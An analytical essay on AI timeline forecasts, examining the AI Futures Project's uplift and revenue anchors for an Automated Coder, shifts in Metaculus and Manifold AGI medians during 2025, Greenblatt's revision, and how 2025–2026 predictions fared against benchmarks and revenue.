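Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at the milestone. The excess over 1x doubles, and it has to grow from 1 to 19. Uplift therefore reaches 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty. Reaching 20x takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model gives 32x at the milestone, but the forecasters lowered it to 20x because the model doesn't account for companies also being able to use AI inefficiently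 on coding tasks.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 7 months | 30 months | February 2029 |
| Milestone needs 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
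| Milestone needs 100x | 33 months | May 2029 |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time but depends only logarithmically on the other two inputs, so even a fivefold error in the required uplift changes it by less than a year.

### How good are the uplift figures?

The 1.04x comes from an experiment that METR (2026) reported in February. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in its earlier study and 4% less for newly recruited ones, equivalent to uplifts of 1.22x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include no speed-up. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound, which is reasonable because some developers refused to take part and others held back the tasks that AI would have helped with most. The data were also months old by August and covered open-source projects, not AI companies.

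The upper figure, 4x, is the geometric mean of answers to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report, cites the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to similar surveys. Kokotajlo's 2x lies between the experimental and survey figures. It also takes into account Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labour, which should be lower than the figure for coding alone.

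People also mean different things by "faster". In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording. With AI, a researcher can quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but the project may hardly need it. Whether an AI company could do without its engineers depends more on value, so a survey that people answer in terms of speed will make that milestone look too close.

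METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how far developers in the early-2025 experiment had overestimated AI's help. METR could see public work from two of the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also doubtful, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

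The doubling time matters more, and it rests on less evidence. In surveys at Anthropic, estimated uplift was 1.25x for a model released in September 2025 and 4x for Mythos Preview the following spring. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, so the forecasters corrected the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

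The forecasters argue that staff bias does not matter much here unless it has been increasing. That is right if staff always double the true excess over 1x, because the doubling time stays the same. But the two surveys differed. The first gives a median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, and the second gives a geometric mean. Bias could also have grown as better agents led people to do more low-value tasks. If the 1.25x was accurate but the 4x in speed was really 2x in value, the excess grew fourfold instead of twelvefold, and the corrected doubling time would be 6.3 months instead of 3.5.

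In METR's May survey, the same people estimated value uplift for different years, which allows another check. The median respondent estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The growth from 2025 to 2026 implies that the uplift above 1x doubled in about seven months, which would put the Automated Coder in August 2028. The expected growth from 2026 to 2027 implies a doubling time of about 20 months and a date in 2033. Few of these respondents work at leading AI companies, and they may be bad at predicting exponential growth. Still, their expectations show that exponential growth is an assumption, which people who use AI every day don't necessarily share.

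Limited human attention is one reason the curve might bend. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything the agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half of their working week. If people must spend a fraction *h* of the original working time on each task, uplift cannot exceed 1/*h*. An uplift of 20x therefore requires cutting human involvement, including time spent checking, to at most a twentieth of the original time. Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents. These may be enough, but attention is already scarce even at Anthropic, which faces less friction than any other company.

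A reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that speeding up human coders, by however much, does not show that AI can produce anything without them. If people do the last 5% of the work and agents cannot do it at all, uplift could be 20x, yet a company that lost its engineers would finish nothing. This is a fair objection to the simple formula. The AI Futures Project partly answers it in the full model, which assumes that agents eventually learn to do every coding task and works out the uplift at the milestone from that assumption. But the assumption is also open to doubt, and direct tests of agents working alone would be better evidence than any survey of how much they help people.

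### Revenue as an anchor

For the third anchor, the project fits an exponential curve to the leading developer's annualised revenue as a function of capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year in August. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow and use a median of 5x to 7x a year. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the milestone.

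Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow about 15-fold to reach an illustrative target of $1 trillion a year. If revenue grew 6x a year, that would take 18 months, until February 2028. At 3x a year, it would take 29 months, until January 2029.

Revenue is a useful anchor because it measures what customers actually pay, so forecasters don't have to trust employees' impressions of being faster. But it makes the forecast for the Automated Coder depend on adoption across many companies, when that milestone needs adoption in only one. If security reviews at large banks held revenue growth to 3x instead of 6x, the forecast would slip by 11 months, even though agents had not become any worse at coding. Anchoring on revenue therefore breaks the rule that friction moves only the economic date. It also already accounts for weak adoption, so pushing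 the forecast back again because few people use general agents would count the same evidence twice.

Including revenue in the forecast is somewhat justified because revenue pays for compute. The project also acknowledges that revenue depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers, neither of which is a good measure of coding ability.

### From the model's date to a forecast

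All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would provide, because the same people chose the inputs for each anchor and all three dates depend on the same assumed growth in effective compute. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift figures. Anchors can also give conflicting results. In an exchange about *AI 2027* published by Second Thoughts, a critic noted that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the project's own estimate, while revenue, which later passed the prediction, had reached 80%.

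The forecasters then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, as he had with an earlier model, and because a lack of good training data may limit progress more than the model assumes. Halstead cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The adjusted medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, but the dates by which each forecaster was 90% confident ranged from April 2030 to October 2070. An AI Futures Project forecaster says another year of data should usually narrow the uncertainty. It can widen if progress disappoints, because the remaining probability is then spread over more years, in which compute and research staff are expected to grow more slowly.

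These forecasts all assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Predicting the actual date also requires allowing for pauses and regulation.

The forecasters derived an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x from METR's report on Anthropic. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the August set, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues applied Bayes' rule by keeping only the model's simulated histories that matched the 1.7x. This gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring the histories to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May gave a later date.

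Discarding every history that does not match the 1.7x treats that figure as certain, though METR's own range for the overall acceleration was wide. Suppose a report like METR's is five times as likely if the true speed-up is at least 1.7x as if it is smaller. A 4% chance of a speed-up that large then rises only to 17%, and the report would have to be 24 times as likely to bring the chance to 50%. The 4% also deserves little trust, because it came from a model that may have been wrong about how research speeds up. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the possibilities a forecaster has listed. When the evidence was unlikely under all of them, the list needs revising. The forecasters tried to work out where the model had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

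## How public forecasts moved during 2025

Public forecasts of AGI moved later in 2025, but the size of the move depends heavily on which two dates one compares, and part of it would have happened in any uneventful year. The forecasters who explained their revisions also gave several reasons that have little to do with general-purpose agents. The move is therefore weaker evidence that disappointing agents changed informed opinion than people often claim.

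### The Metaculus median

The most quoted series comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), whose criteria include assembling a model car. Saved copies of its page give the median and often the quartiles, the dates by which forecasters put the chance of arrival at 25% and 75%. Other sources recorded the median between the dates of those copies. Wiblin gives figures for the start of 2025 and for January 2026. *Forecasting AGI*, a February 2025 post, surveyed every AGI prediction market its author could find. A question on Manifold, a play-money betting site, recorded the median in December 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* recorded it in February 2026.

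| Snapshot | Median | Quartiles | Years from snapshot to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 22 December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027, April 2043 | 7.0 |
| Wiblin, start of 2025 | July 2031 | – | 6.5 |
| *Forecasting AGI*, 4 February 2025 | mid-2030 | December 2026, March 2039 | 5.4 |
| Metaculus, 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026, April 2038 | 5.1 |
| Metaculus, 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027, December 2041 | 6.9 |
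| Metaculus, 25 October 2025 | May 2033 | – | 7.6 |
| Manifold, 24 December 2025 | May 2033 | – | 7.4 |
| Wiblin, 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | – | 7.8 |
| Longterm Wiki, 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | – | 7.1 |
| Metaculus, 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | – | 6.4 |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029, June 2041 | 6.7 |

Wiblin's two figures are 28 months apart, which he rounds to two and a half years. The two December snapshots are 16 months apart, and the February low and January high are 43 months apart. All three gaps measure how much forecasts lengthened in 2025. The 43-month gap starts from a brief burst of optimism after OpenAI's first reasoning models, when the median moved 21 months earlier in two months. The median had been fairly stable before that. It was already October 2031 in July 2023, after falling from mid-2057 in a year, according to The Decoder's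 *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

The last column, the wait until AGI, is often more useful than the date. If forecasters learned nothing and AGI could not have arrived yet, the date would not change and the wait would shrink by a year every year. By Wiblin's figures, the wait instead grew over a year from 6.5 to 7.8 years. Between the December snapshots it grew by only about five months. By June 2026 it was 6.7 years, slightly shorter than in December 2024, although the forecast date was still 13 months later than it had been then.

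### How much the calendar explains

A forecaster's median date for AGI also moves later as time passes without it. If she gave AGI some chance of arriving in 2025 and it didn't, she has to spread that probability over the remaining years, which pushes her median back even if she has learned nothing else.

The December 2024 snapshot is detailed enough to estimate this effect. The lower quartile, median and upper quartile were 2.6, 7.0 and 18.3 years away, each about 2.6 or 2.7 times the one before. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a scale of ratios, fits that pattern well and puts about 9% of the probability in the first year. Once that year has passed, the remaining 91% is all there is, so the new median is the point that the old curve reached at

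9% + 91%/2 ≈ 54.5%

That point is about 8.2 years after December 2024, in March 2033, and the median recorded on 24 December 2025 was May 2033. An uneventful year would therefore account for nearly all of the median's move to a later date between the two Decembers. The 9% figure depends on the assumed curve, but any curve with a quarter of its probability before July 2027 must have a fair amount of that quarter in the first year or so.

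The same calculation from the February low gives a median of about November 2031 by the end of January 2026. That accounts for 20 months of the 43-month shift. The other 23 reflect a change in forecasters' views or in who was forecasting.

### Who was forecasting

Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√*n*. If all 1,741 forecasts on the August page still counted, the newest 55 or so would carry half the weight. The median therefore mostly reflects the forecasts of the few dozen people who updated most recently, and it can move sharply when news brings a particular group back to the question.

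Newcomers can have the same effect. The number of forecasters rose from 1,437 to 1,499 between 22 December and 22 February, when the median dropped to its low. If those 62 newcomers had also made the latest 62 forecasts, they would have held about 56% of the weight. Some existing forecasters surely updated during those weeks too, so the true share was lower. The published median doesn't show how much of the early optimism came from people changing their minds and how much came from enthusiasts joining. The totals also don't show who stopped paying attention, because a person who made one forecast in 2021 still counts as a forecaster.

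The median also depends on the forecast's criteria. *Forecasting AGI* judged in February 2025 that robotics and a strict coding test were the criteria furthest from being met, and that robotics would probably be met last. A year of bad browser agents therefore gave a careful forecaster little reason to move this median.

The easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, involves no robot.

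| Snapshot | Median | Quartiles | Years from snapshot to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | December 2026 | September 2025, October 2029 | 2.0 |
| Metaculus, 2 March 2025 | October 2026 | September 2025, May 2029 | 1.6 |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | December 2025, May 2030 | 1.8 |
| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026, June 2030 | 1.6 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | September 2027 | – | 1.9 |
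| Metaculus, 20 March 2026 | April 2028 | – | 2.1 |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026, March 2032 | 2.0 |

For a year and a half, the median forecast stayed about two years away. Forecasters may have been too optimistic each time, but the criteria could also explain the delay. AI companies have little reason to build a model that masters an old Atari game or was trained on hardly any SAT exams, so the predicted date can keep getting later even as models improve.

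### Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and *Will we get AGI before 2029?* require a publicly announced system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people bet real money on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. Manifold's definition is closer to what most people mean by AGI. *Forecasting AGI* gives the February prices, The Information gives the real-money prices around the end of the year, and Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives Kalshi's prices in April 2026.

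| Question | 4 February 2025 | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: AGI before 2028 | 47% | 15% (29 October) | 15% (9 May) |
| Manifold: AGI before 2029 | 57% | 26% (30 October) | 29% (18 April) |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI by the end of the year | 24% | 11–15% for 2026 | 15% (3 April) |
| Polymarket: the same | 27% | 11–15% for 2026 | – |

The passing of 2025 without AGI explains much less of Manifold's fall. In February, traders gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving before 2026. Ruling that out would have lowered the chance of arrival before 2028 from 47% to (47 − 14)/(100 − 14), or 38%, but the market's probability fell to 15%. Traders behaved as if the events of 2025 were about 3.5 times as likely if AGI doesn't arrive before 2028 as if it does. For the 2029 market, the ratio is a little under 3. In the worked example, the sceptic used a ratio of 4.5 for low use of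 agents and the other forecaster used 1.5, so the traders' revision was fairly close to the sceptic's.

The starting price may have been too high. The 2028 market had 271 traders by October, all using play money, so a few enthusiasts could have kept the price up in the excitement of early 2025. A moderator also changed the rules on 2 November, according to Manifold, but prices had already fallen by then. The markets now resolve "no" whenever another market about the year of AGI does, and otherwise get a closer review.

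Manifold's *AGI When?* market resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a demanding Turing test. Its page displays the expected year, which is a mean. This was 2031 on 8 April 2025, 2034 on 18 May, 2038 on 7 March 2026 and 2046 two months later, but Manifold's price for AGI before 2028 was the same in May 2026 as in October 2025. Forecasters should mostly ignore the expected year because a mean depends heavily on the most distant dates. Moving a tenth of the probability from 2040 to 2100 delays the mean by six years and leaves a median of 2033 unchanged.

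The announcement markets track whether OpenAI will say it has achieved AGI, which is a different question from whether it has. *Forecasting AGI* points out that OpenAI could announce AGI to promote its products, or avoid doing so because a declaration had financial consequences under its contract with Microsoft. Polymarket's traders gave a 2025 announcement a 27% chance in February, and the last trades put it at 0.1%, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. The traders had overrated the chance of an announcement in February, and they roughly halved that estimate for 2026.

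### Greenblatt's revision

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, published the reasons for his forecast of when AI research and development would be fully automated. He did this in August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out.

| Full automation of AI R&D | January 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

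Greenblatt had thought a jump plausible for 2025 but saw no sign of one, so he expected doubling times of about 170 days over the next two years. He built this forecast in three steps.

The first step is a one-month horizon at 80% success, the point at which he thinks automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, so reaching a working month takes a 400-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings. At 170 days per doubling, that would take four years, until about August 2029. Reaching it by the start of 2028, which he gave a 25% chance, would have required a doubling every 96 days.

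Second, an AI that can usually do month-long benchmark tasks still cannot do everything a research engineer does. He estimated a median of around two years to close this gap, even with help from AI. Third, research involves more than engineering, and he thought this would add between three months and a year and a half.

Adding the central figures gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits his 45% chance of arrival before 2033. Early dates lost the most probability because arrival before 2029 needs all three steps to go unusually fast. He therefore concluded that most scenarios with full automation before 2028 now required a breakthrough that broke the trend.

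The odds he gave for arrival before 2029 fell by a factor of 1.9, much less than the fall in Manifold's odds for its own milestone. He also considered that software horizons had grown on or slightly above trend, which made it safer to extrapolate a fast trend for years and might have raised the chance of arrival by 2033. He decided that the absence of a jump outweighed this.

A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into GPT-5, since OpenAI may have built it to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. The objection has some force, because the model's release prompted his post. But Greenblatt relied on the whole year's trend, and he noted that it was also consistent with a single improvement when OpenAI released o3, followed by ordinary progress. He doesn't mention browsing, booking or office work in his reasons or his three steps. His revision is evidence about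 how fast coding agents improved in the first eight months of the year, so forecasters can't cite it as a reaction to the failure of general-purpose agents.

### A revision that came from the model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new version of its model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Much of the difference came from new assumptions about how far AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding, so the later date does not by itself show that the year's evidence refuted the *AI 2027* scenario.

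Such an assumption can move a forecast by years. Suppose the milestone is ten years away at the 2025 pace of progress, and AI assistance raises that pace at a continuous annual rate *g*. The wait is then ln(1 + 10*g*)/*g* years, which is 4.0 years if *g* is 0.4, 5.5 if it is 0.2, and 6.9 if it is 0.1. A modeller who lowers *g* from 0.4 to 0.1 therefore pushes the date back by almost three years, even with no new evidence about agents.

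Wiblin reports that the group's first round of modelling left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and that including it added one to two years to its forecast. Because of this difficulty, a company whose AI writes 90% of its code could be progressing no faster than before. The rest of the revision came from other changes.

The popular account also exaggerates the retreat by starting from the scenario's timeline instead of its writers' forecast. Wiblin notes that when the group published the scenario in April 2025, its writers already expected a superhuman coder to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in the story.

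### How much of the move agents caused

Wiblin gives the fullest account of why opinion in the AI industry changed, though he says he is not that confident in it. Two of his reasons concern how agents performed. Skill at problems with checkable answers did not transfer to chores such as booking flights, and AI was far less useful at work than its demonstrations suggested. If agents have since become better at working alone, he thinks it is because Anthropic trained its models directly on such tasks. That gives no new reason to expect skills to transfer without direct training, so better agents should shorten timelines by less than they would have if the skill had emerged on its own.

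His other reasons, which do not depend on general-purpose agents, are the cost of longer thinking time, the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, the lack of visible progress on continual learning, and the realisation that AI research involves much more than software engineering. Slower progress also delays a median forecast by more than it might seem to. Wiblin expects AI companies to have absorbed much of the world's spare chips, electricity and technical staff by about 2032, after which growth in all three has to slow. Any probability pushed past that date is therefore spread over years when these inputs grow more slowly.

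It is harder to tell how much GPT-5's reception affected the forecasts. Wiblin thinks a story popular among journalists and academics, that the model's failure proved progress had stopped, is clearly wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The weakly general median was two weeks earlier at the end of August than in mid-July. By 9 August, the general AI median was already 27 months later than its February low, and two days is probably too short for the launch to account for most of that, even though Metaculus weights recent forecasts heavily. On Manifold, the expected year of AGI had already moved three years later between April and May.

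The autumn change in forecasts fits the disappointment story better. Between 9 August and 25 October, the median forecast for general AI moved another ten months later, only about two of which reflect the passage of time. During those weeks, GPT-5's reputation settled, ChatGPT agent was losing users and Karpathy said that capable agents were a decade away. The effects of these events can't be separated using the dates alone.

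The poor results of agents outside coding are therefore one of several causes of the 23 months of movement that the passage of time doesn't explain, and changes in who was forecasting had an unknown effect. It seems reasonable to guess that those results explain less than half of the 23 months, or under a year. A forecaster who has already lowered her odds because general agents did badly should not lower them again because Metaculus moved, since some of the people behind that move were reacting to the same failures.

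## Scoring the 2025 revisions against 2026

A forecaster who moved her median arrival date for a general AI remote worker from 2031 to 2034 during 2025 will not learn for years which date was better. But most reasons for such a move imply something about the next year or two. If she expected progress on long tasks to slow, she can check whether it did.

Scoring the revisions against 2026 only works if forecasters make predictions that could prove wrong early. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives the company some credit for naming a date but wishes it had also made intermediate predictions. Redwood then works out what would have to happen in the years up to 2027 for the prediction to come true.

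In his August 2025 revision, Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's revised tasks, so at that rate the best models would have reached about 24 hours by 20 November 2026. METR reported about a work week, or 40 hours. So the horizon had doubled about every 135 days, the pace Greenblatt had measured for the first part of 2025 and had not expected to last.

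If horizons double every 135 days, the first of his three steps, a one-month horizon at 80% success, comes in October 2028 instead of August 2029. The ten-month difference is rough because METR changed its tasks again between the two measurements. He was too pessimistic about this step, and the 2026 horizon figures can't test the other two.

### Forecasts made for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked volunteers to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared the answers of 421 people with what happened.

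| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
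| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were roughly right about benchmarks and far too low on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, whose starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting point, so the outdated figure explains around 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew about 4.8 times. Forecasters could also give a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges did contain it for the benchmarks, but only 58% did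 for revenue.

OSWorld is the row that best shows the difficulty of judging agents' prospects from a benchmark. Scores on this computer-use benchmark rose faster than these fairly bullish forecasters expected, in the same year that ChatGPT agent lost most of its users. The scores were a poor guide to whether an agent could get through a restaurant's booking page, because agents can do much of OSWorld without using a graphical interface and its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July.

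Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. On the research-related benchmarks, the first group's average score was −0.014 and the second group's was +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). People with short timelines expected higher scores on FrontierMath, but neither group's forecasts were noticeably better.

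The 2025 benchmark results were about equally probable on short and long timelines, so they are no reason to move from one view to the other. People can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks benchmarks measure little of what a job requires. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example. However, nine in ten of the survey's respondents expected machines to reach the milestone by 2040, so "long timelines" here mostly meant the 2030s. The survey hardly tested the views of people who expect AGI in the second half of the century.

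Cotra came third of the 421. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she found that her predictions had been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and too low on revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion. She notes that people usually assume forecasters make the opposite mistakes, underrating test scores and overrating practical use. Revenue could be surprisingly high despite low use of general agents because the money was coming from chatbots and coding tools.

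### Forecasts made for 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

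Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that collects predictions from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined it in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
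| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

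Todd was more bullish than most of the panel on FrontierMath, but he did not expect a score above 90% until 2030, which was more than three years too late. He blames two habits. First, he often put his forecast halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the older, slower one, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Second, he underestimated steady progress from low scores. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in some period, the same pace takes it from 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting something closer to 12%. He says he corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards.

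His timing makes the record look more one-sided than it is. He scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when those that were too low could already have failed but those that were too high still had two months to come true. His prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may be too high, since Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was running at an annual rate of about $108 billion in the third quarter. But this bias can't explain misses as large as those in maths, and it doesn't affect the forecasts for 2025, which had already come due.

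The correct forecasts were about the wider economy. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of it would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Like most of the panel, he expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he found none. This counts against anyone who took the promise of a digital workforce literally, but it doesn't distinguish among the other forecasters, because nearly all of them predicted it.

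Cotra's forecast for 2026 became outdated much sooner. On 14 January she predicted that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By February METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she put more weight on a simple count. The model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person longer than eight hours. She guessed, again in Planned Obsolescence, that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

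METR's November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of her January range and well below her February guess. She seems to have started too low and then overcorrected, although her February guess was a prediction of what a perfect measurement would find, and METR still has few long tasks.

She also doubted that the measured time horizon would remain a good gauge of skill. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging task, but they can divide a month-long software project fairly well. An agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size by handing parts to other agents, and its measured horizon could rise sharply without any matching gain in skill. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take a person two months.

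Her January forecasts for specific tasks show where she misjudged difficulty. She gave AI roughly a one-in-five chance of being able, by the end of 2026, to write a paper from scratch that was fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She thought it about four times as likely that an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests. By October AI had solved hundreds of open maths problems. The party forecast is much harder to score, and she planned to rely on the judgement of friends who know the models well for items like it.

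### The AI Futures Project's year

The later dates in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) depended heavily on the assumption that, until coding was fully automated, AI would speed up research less than the group had previously thought. Evidence from 2026 could test this assumption.

By April the group had reversed part of the move. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave METR's revised task suite and three new models as its main reasons. Both men had estimated that time horizons were doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate to four months and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one year. That removes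 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so around a third of his 17-month move came from his judgement about the required horizon and the rest mostly from the measured trend.

The August update, described earlier for its three anchors, shortened the forecasts only slightly. It also checked the *AI 2027* scenario against events, which the AI Futures Project judged to be moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and reaches the Automated Coder about 1.75 years later. At 75% speed, the same stretch takes

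1.75 / 0.75 ≈ 2.3 years

which gives mid-2027, while at 60% speed the date is early 2028. In April the group had put the pace at about 65%. Some of the rise may reflect a change in method, since in August the group dropped several older predictions from the comparison. The calculation also assumes that reality keeps the same speed relative to a story in which progress itself accelerates.

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also put the chance of an AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The largest single reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which they backed with several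 calculations.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x speed-up from AI | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
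| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The authors published quickly and thought the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the conclusion. They also note that staff may overstate how much AI helps them, and that most of the simple methods ignore any further acceleration from AI, which would make the dates they give too late.

The evidence is thinner than the number of methods suggests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that there is far less public evidence for the 1.7x than for the faster growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores. If overall progress sped up by only 1.3x, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be 1.24x. That is about what the authors assume for May and would hardly have called for a new forecast.

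The comparison with *AI 2027* also changed sharply. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the scenario would reach a 1.7x speed-up in about April 2027, which puts reality five months ahead of it. In August, the project's estimates of AI's help with research were well behind the scenario. The change over those three months could reflect a real surge, but it rests on one redacted report, so it is a shaky basis for extrapolation.

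Critics have attacked different parts of the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they concern only the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that is expert at everything. Data from other fields may be slow to collect however good the researchers are. He also thinks that growth in compute for experiments, as distinct from training, probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, less of the acceleration will compound.

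Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the shift is in the right direction but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He suspects that many people are catching up on evidence they ignored for months, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace. Naam compares *AI 2027* with the companies' own records of everyday work. He calculates that, at 80% success, the scenario implies task lengths more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google see internally. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts. Actual progress is far behind the scenario on this measure, so whether *AI 2027* is on track depends on whether one judges it by benchmarks and revenue or by work inside the companies.

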